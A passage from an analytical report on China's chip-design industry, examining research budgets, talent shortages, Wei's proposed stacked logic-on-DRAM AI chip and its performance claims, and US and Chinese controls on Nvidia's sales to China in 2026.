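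Companies have good commercial reasons to design cheap chips. Many of these products can use older process nodes, which cost less and are available from Chinese foundries. The customers, such as makers of phones and household appliances, are often nearby. Computer processors take longer to develop and need software written for them. But the market for cheap chips is easy to enter, so many companies do, and prices fall. Profit at Bestechnic, the maker of wireless-earphone chips whose sales fell in the first half of 2026, also fell, by 43.9%. 吴 and 李 blame similar products and price wars in a market that has stopped growing quickly. Margins are higher abroad, but Randall found that customers there were increasingly looking for non-Chinese suppliers.

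As a remedy, Wei advised companies in 2024 to improve their products through repeated versions, build design methods suited to those products and work with foundries as technical partners. He also urged them to use China's strength in finding new applications, given its 1.4 billion consumers. In Beijing in 2026, he extended this advice from chips to whole systems, asking companies to develop chips, software and equipment together and to avoid blindly following trends.

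These recommendations suit large companies best. A foundry has little reason to adapt its process for a customer with 50 staff and small orders. The advice on applications could even reinforce the present mix of chips, because a company looking for new uses among Chinese consumers will often design another consumer chip. Gong Chao, the Tongji University researcher, was more specific when he suggested to 吴 and 李 that designers move into automotive chips and chips for inference (running AI models after training), and sign long-term contracts for foundry and packaging capacity.

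### Margins and research budgets

Price competition leaves less money for research. In March 2023, Wei compared 22 design companies listed on Shanghai's STAR Market with US chip companies, using 2021 accounts. According to DIGITIMES, he found that the Chinese companies had an average gross margin of 46.9%, compared with 62% for the US companies. He also found that they spent 25.5% of revenue on research and development, while the US companies spent 17%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, which for a fabless company is mainly the cost of manufacturing, packaging and testing.

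On these averages, a Chinese company with sales of $100 keeps $46.90 after production costs and spends $25.50 of that on research, leaving $21.40 for all other expenses and profit. An American company with the same sales keeps $62, spends $17 on research and has $45 left. Research therefore takes more than half of the Chinese company's gross profit and just over a quarter of the American company's.

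The Chinese companies spend a higher share of their revenue on research but a smaller sum, because they are much smaller, so the share is a poor guide to research capacity. The 22 companies together spent $1.1 billion on research, an average of $50 million each. A US company spending 17% of its revenue on research could match all 22 with sales of about $6.5 billion. In 2024 Nvidia's revenue was $124.4 billion and that of Will Semiconductor, the only mainland company in the world's top ten, was $3.0 billion, according to 大公国际 (2025), a Chinese credit-rating agency. At Wei's average shares, Nvidia would spend about $21 billion on research and Will about $0.8 billion. These are illustrations, not the companies' actual budgets.

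The size of the sum matters because much of the cost of designing a chip is fixed. A company needs roughly the same engineers, software and masks for an advanced processor whether it sells ten thousand or ten million. A small company can pay for fewer attempts, and one failed design can use up its budget. Splitting research spending among thousands of companies makes the problem worse, even if the national total is large.

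Wei's sample was probably more research-heavy than the industry as a whole, since the STAR Market was set up for technology companies. His American group was described only as chip companies, so it may have included manufacturers as well as designers. For both reasons, the general gap in margins is more convincing than its exact size.

Margins have since improved for many listed companies. Net profit at the 37 digital-chip designers in the half-year analysis reached 31% of sales in 2026. Even without Longsys and GigaDevice, the two big memory companies, that share rose from about 12% to 24%. The median company's profit nearly quadrupled, from RMB 86 million to RMB 334 million, so the improvement extended well beyond a few leaders. But much of it coincided with a sharp rise in memory prices, and the unlisted companies, which are most of those Wei counts, publish no comparable results. If the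 leaders spend these profits on research before prices fall again, their products could improve.

### Senior engineers

More money for research will help less if too few people can lead the work. The staff shortage Wei reports is now only at the top level, and Randall also found enough junior and mid-level engineers in 2025. DIGITIMES's *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion* lists high-end talent among the gaps that AI has exposed.

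Universities can train more graduates within a few years, but a senior chip architect must have taken several difficult designs from specification to mass production. An industry that sells mostly simple chips gives few engineers that experience. Those few are scattered across many companies, because each new company needs someone to lead its first design.

Companies compete for these people on pay. Randall reports that many engineers can command world-leading salaries and move easily between employers, and describes this as a vicious circle that has lasted five years. High pay adds to the operating costs Wei complained about in 2024 and reduces any advantage Chinese companies might have from cheaper research staff. Job-hopping spreads knowledge between companies, but a complex processor takes years to finish, and a team that loses its leaders halfway may have to repeat much of the work.

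Wei proposes better talent policy, properly carried out. Tax breaks, housing or research grants might attract experienced engineers from abroad, but if local governments use them to compete with one another, the same people will mostly just move between Chinese cities. Fewer and larger design teams would make better use of the senior engineers China already has and give younger ones more chances to work on difficult chips.

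## AI chips and dependence on Nvidia's GPUs

Since 2024, Wei has argued that Chinese companies should stop trying to catch up with Nvidia by making their own versions of its GPUs. He wants them to design AI chips that work differently and do not need the newest process nodes.

### Wei's argument

Wei made this case in most detail to chip executives in Shenzhen on 25 November 2025. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert:domestic 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM processes* contains a full translation. He said AI needs algorithms, data and computing power, and that computing power is the scarcest. He estimated that China has about one-seventh as much of it as America. Developers get most of their computing power from Nvidia's GPUs, program them through Nvidia's CUDA platform and build models that suit both. Wei calls this a triple dependency, of models, chip architecture and software. Each makes the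 others harder to change, because a model tuned for GPUs runs badly on other chips and a new chip without software attracts few users. Because Nvidia is American, Washington can slow Chinese AI by restricting the company's exports.

A Chinese company can design its own GPU, but export controls keep it from manufacturing the chip on the most advanced nodes, which Wei puts at 5 nm and below. Much of a GPU's speed comes from packing in more transistors, so a copy made on an older node will be slower than the original, however good the design. Wei concludes that China must "decisively abandon the U.S. technological route" and compete on architecture.

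Wei's claim about the dependency is well supported, but his conclusion is harder to defend. A slower GPU that runs existing software may be more useful to a developer than a better chip that doesn't. Nvidia could also adopt a good new architecture and have TSMC make it at 4 nm, which would put the Chinese version behind again.

### From path dependence to "system thinking"

In his December 2024 ICCAD speech, Wei called the problem "path dependence". According to Geopolitechs, he said that following another country's technical route may look like a shortcut but leaves China reacting one step at a time. That month Washington had restricted 24 types of chip-making equipment and three categories of software and put 140 more Chinese companies on a trade blacklist. "External advanced resources are now closed to China," Wei said, as quoted in The Star's *China must innovate in semiconductor design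 or fall behind the global market*. He recommended new computing architectures and three-dimensional integration (stacking chips).

In September 2025, Wei took the argument to a forum in Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Top China silicon figure calls on country to stop using Nvidia GPUs*, citing Bloomberg, reports that he said Asia's imitation of American AI development could become "lethal". His warning covered the whole approach, including algorithms as well as the purchase of Nvidia's chips. He conceded that China's chip industry was years behind those of the United States and Taiwan. He called for processors designed specifically to train large language models but did not describe one. He cited the developer DeepSeek as an example of Chinese progress. Its algorithms are efficient, but it is a poor example of independence because it trained its best-known models on Nvidia GPUs.

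Wei's article that November, Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era Is a Bet on Disruptive* (2025), very probably comes from the same occasion. It draws on his remarks of 11 September at Caixin's Asia Vision Forum, which was held in Singapore according to Caixin Global's *Asia New Vision Forum 2025, Sept 11-13, 2025* (2025). According to Caixin's AI-generated summary, Wei wrote that the United States wanted to keep China two chip generations behind and that China's strength lay in building large computing systems from less advanced chips.

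The summary also says that China now makes half the chips it uses, up from 13.5% in 2013. In TechInsights' figures for 2025, production in China is only 18% of the market. Wei's design total for 2024, $89.1 billion, is about half of the $183 billion market, so he may have counted chips that Chinese companies design, wherever they are made. If so, the 50% includes chips made by TSMC and is weak evidence of independence.

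By November 2026 Wei's tone had softened. At ICCAD in Beijing he called for open cooperation and advised companies to move from "chip thinking" to "system thinking" and to explore advanced packaging, new architectures and the use of AI in chip design, 北京日报 reported. 199IT reported that he warned of continued gaps in basic technology and supporting software. Neither report mentions Nvidia or a break with the American route. The practical advice is still close to that of 2024. If each Chinese chip is weaker, the maker has to make up the difference through packaging, the network between chips and software. A week later Wei told a training course that competition had shifted from single technologies to whole industrial ecosystems, 新浪网 reported.

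### The cost of leaving CUDA

Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006 so that programmers could use its GPUs for general calculations. The main AI frameworks, such as PyTorch, were developed largely on Nvidia hardware. Most developers now write in a framework and seldom use CUDA directly, so they can move a standard model to another chip if the chip's maker supports the framework well.

The low-level code is the expensive part of switching from Nvidia's GPUs to other chips. Engineers have to rewrite routines that they tuned by hand for Nvidia's memory layout and number formats, then check that the model still trains to the same quality. A cluster of thousands of chips also needs reliable software to pass data between them, and a failed training run can waste weeks of machine time. A company racing to release its next model has good reason to delay the switch, even if the industry as a whole would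 gain from it.

Google trains its Gemini models on its own processors, called TPUs, which shows that a company can train leading models without GPUs. Google designs the chips, the framework and the models itself, and it can have TSMC make the chips. China, by contrast, has several competing makers of AI chips, each with its own software. A developer who leaves CUDA must choose among them, and each has too few users to attract the free tools and experienced programmers that make CUDA convenient. In July 2026 DIGITIMES listed control of the ecosystem among the gaps that AI had exposed in China's chip-design industry.

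### Reconfigurable computing and Wei's stake in it

Wei favours reconfigurable chips, an architecture from his own research field. A GPU follows a stream of instructions, and thousands of its arithmetic units do the same operation on different data. It keeps sending intermediate results back to some form of memory. A reconfigurable chip has a grid of arithmetic units with switchable connections. Before a task starts, software determines which calculations use the results of others, then sets each unit's operation and the links between units. Data can then flow directly from one unit to the next, which saves time and energy.

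Wei calls such processors software-defined chips. In Shenzhen he described AI hardware as progressing from general processors to specialised chips such as Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend, then to GPUs such as Nvidia's H100, and finally to software-defined chips. This order favours Wei's own field by ending with the technology he studies, and it places GPUs after the TPU although they were widely used for AI before the TPU existed.

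Wei wants flexible chips because no single algorithm covers every use. The examples he gave, LeNet, AlexNet and LRCN, all predate the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Most of these models rely on the same few operations, mainly multiplying large matrices, which favours a chip that does those operations very well. Flexibility still has some value because developers keep changing the details. But GPUs are flexible too, and a reconfigurable chip depends even more on its software, because a poor configuration leaves many units idle. Wei's approach therefore makes it harder at first to replace Nvidia's CUDA software, although it makes this easier later.

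No shareholding or company that grew out of Wei's research appears in the reports of his speeches, so the only stake documented there is professional. If the state and the industry took his advice, his field would gain money, students and prestige. That is a reason for independent tests of his performance claims, though he knows the technology better than most of his critics.

### The proposal to stack logic on memory

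In the Shenzhen speech, Wei proposed a software-defined chip with 14 nm logic stacked on 18 nm DRAM. He said that Chinese suppliers could provide all of it and that it would perform comparably to Nvidia's 4 nm chips.

The idea is to reduce the time and energy spent moving data. Fetching a 64-bit number from a separate memory chip can take a thousand times the energy of calculating with it, according to Moyer's *Merging Memory and Compute*, and data movement can use as much as 90% of the energy in AI work. Stacking puts the memory directly above or below the logic. In hybrid bonding, the manufacturer joins copper contacts on the two chips without solder, at spacings below ten micrometres, which allows tens or hundreds of thousands of connections per square millimetre. Signals travel micrometres instead of millimetres or more, and many more can travel at once. The arithmetic units then spend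 less time idle, so slower transistors matter less.

The technique works in AMD processors that have extra cache memory bonded on top, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs*. But Nvidia's AI chips already have stacked memory beside the processor in the same package, so Wei's design would offer a smaller saving over them than over a computer with separate memory chips.

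Wei claimed 120 TFLOPS (trillion calculations per second) at about 60 watts. He did not state the precision (how many bits represent each number), and a chip runs much faster with fewer bits. The table compares his figures with those of two Nvidia chips. The B200's 16-bit speed is estimated as a quarter of its 4-bit speed.

| Chip | Precision | TFLOPS | Power (watts) | TFLOPS per watt |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
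| Wei's proposal | Not stated | 120 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020, 7 nm) | 16-bit | 312 | 400 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (4 nm class) | 16-bit | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia B200 (4 nm class) | 4-bit | 10,000 | 1,200 | 8.3 |

Wei reportedly said that the design surpassed the A100. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM Could Match* (2025) points out that it does not do so in total speed, but it could in speed per watt. If Wei's figure is for 16-bit numbers, the design would also be about as efficient as a B200, which would be remarkable for 14 nm logic. If it is for 4-bit numbers, the B200 is four times as efficient as the design. Matching one B200 at 16 bits would take about 21 of Wei's chips, and the links between them would bring back some of the data movement that stacking removes.

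He also said that a computing centre built this way could reach a zettaFLOPS (a billion TFLOPS), use 85% less energy than one with a traditional architecture and cost 57% as much. By his figures, it would need about 8.3 million chips, which would draw 500 megawatts before cooling and networking. The 85% saving implies that the traditional system delivers only 0.3 TFLOPS per watt, well below even the A100. Unless the figures are for different numerical precisions, Wei was not comparing his design with a modern Nvidia system.

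No working chip is known to exist. Tom's Hardware called the proposal strictly hypothetical and found no evidence that Chinese companies could build it with the technology available to them. The translated speech describes no prototype or test. The DIGITIMES headline *China's new 3D hybrid-bonded AI chip rivals Nvidia's 4nm class* therefore overstates Wei's evidence.

Heat from the logic chip passes into the memory, and DRAM loses its stored charge faster as it warms, so it has to refresh its data more often and eventually becomes unreliable. This may be why the design draws only 60 watts, which also limits its speed. Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, would also be lower. If 90% of the logic chips and 90% of the memory chips work and the manufacturer bonds them without first sorting out the bad ones, only 81% of the pairs will have two working chips, and any bonding failures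 will reduce the yield further.

The high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's chips is under US export controls, which Beijing has pressed Washington to relax because they hold back Huawei's AI chips, according to a Financial Times report relayed by DW. Wei's design would have the advantage of avoiding that memory. But it would need millions of DRAM chips, already in short supply in 2026, and a great deal of 14 nm foundry capacity, because each processor does so little computation.

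Companies outside China also stack chips. Memory makers worldwide are adopting hybrid bonding, according to TechInsights' *The 4F² Breakthrough* (2026). Competitors with access to better nodes can combine them with stacking, so stacking could narrow China's gap for a time without closing it.

### Huawei, Cambricon and the Chinese alternatives in 2026

Huawei has its own plan to avoid the newest nodes. Its "LogicFolding" method, announced in May 2026, stacks layers of circuits to fit more transistors into a given area, whereas Wei's design stacks logic on memory to shorten the distance data travels. Huawei aims to match 1.4 nm chips by 2031 (Cao, 2026, *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?*). Chinese suppliers of design software quickly backed the plan, but analysts told Cao that the suppliers would struggle to end their American rivals' dominance.

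In November Huawei said it had linked Chinese design tools into a working chain and tested it on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). The collaboration also covers three-dimensional designs. The report is evidence that the tools work together, but it names neither the chip nor its process node, so it doesn't show that the tools can produce a rival to Nvidia's chips.

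Sales at Cambricon and Hygon grew rapidly in the first half of 2026, which is better evidence that China can use fewer Nvidia chips. But these sales give little support to Wei's preferred architecture, because Cambricon's processors and Huawei's Ascend are specialised AI chips, which he regards as an earlier stage, and neither is the stacked, software-defined design he proposed.

Beijing and Washington both limited access to Nvidia's chips, so the sales of Chinese chips don't show that customers prefer them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion (about RMB 16 billion) of older-generation AI chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, roughly what Cambricon and Hygon together sold in six months. By late October a seller in mainland China was quoting about three times the previous year's price for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits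 Shipment* (2026). The server may not have sold at that price, but few sellers would ask so much if Chinese chips were plentiful and just as good.

### American and Chinese rules on Nvidia's sales

The United States first restricted these chips in 2022 and later tightened the limits. In January 2026 it began to review, case by case, applications to export the H200 to China. Nvidia had to route the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, through the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

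The US approved far more AI chips for export to China than were delivered. House committee records show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

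By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Its 2025 guidance had already stopped some data-centre projects before construction, including one in the north-west that planned to use Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters report carried by DW (2025). The government can enforce such guidance because most Chinese data centres receive some state money. In August 2026 it let in the first H200s under case-by-case import licences, on terms that kept most of each buyer's allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 chips each.

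Early in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If few chips had arrived by July, most of the stock must have come in the following months, but the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, divided by 600,000 chips, is only $4,000 each. A Chinese university paid about $65,000 per card in October. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold or the estimate is too high. If the estimate is right, Beijing was protecting its own suppliers by giving up chips that could deliver nearly 0.6 zettaFLOPS at 16 bits, as much as almost five million of Wei's proposed chips.

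On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Two days later a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a centre that provides Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-based companies. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop companies from using remote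 access to get around existing limits.

The rule's requirements for foundries may matter more to Chinese chip designers. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre processors unless the designer has US approval, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. A Chinese designer that depends on TSMC could therefore lose access to it even if the designer never buys from Nvidia. This supports Wei's case for designs that Chinese foundries can make.

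### Whether sales to China preserve dependence

Americans disagree about whether Nvidia should sell to China at all. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that it should. In August 2025 he said that the United States would be more likely to win the AI race if the world's AI ran on American technology, according to DW. If Chinese developers keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia earns the money and Chinese chip makers lose the customers they need to improve. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

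Wei's opponents want to preserve the American lead by denying Chinese AI companies computing power. They can point to how much those companies still rely on Nvidia. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. However, it is a small outlet and does not explain the signs, so its claim about every leading model needs better evidence.

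Wei and Huang want opposite results, but both think that GPU sales keep Chinese developers tied to CUDA. Beijing seems to think so too. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

The two American camps are partly concerned with different Chinese rivals. GPU sales to China can hold back its chip makers while speeding up its AI developers, so the choice depends on which effect matters more and how soon. It also depends on China's manufacturing capacity. If Chinese foundries already sell every AI chip they can make, imported GPUs add to China's computing power without taking many customers from Cambricon or Huawei, and Huang's argument is much weaker. The high prices of H200 servers suggest that this was the case in 2026. As Chinese capacity grows, imports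 will displace more domestic sales and his argument will become stronger.
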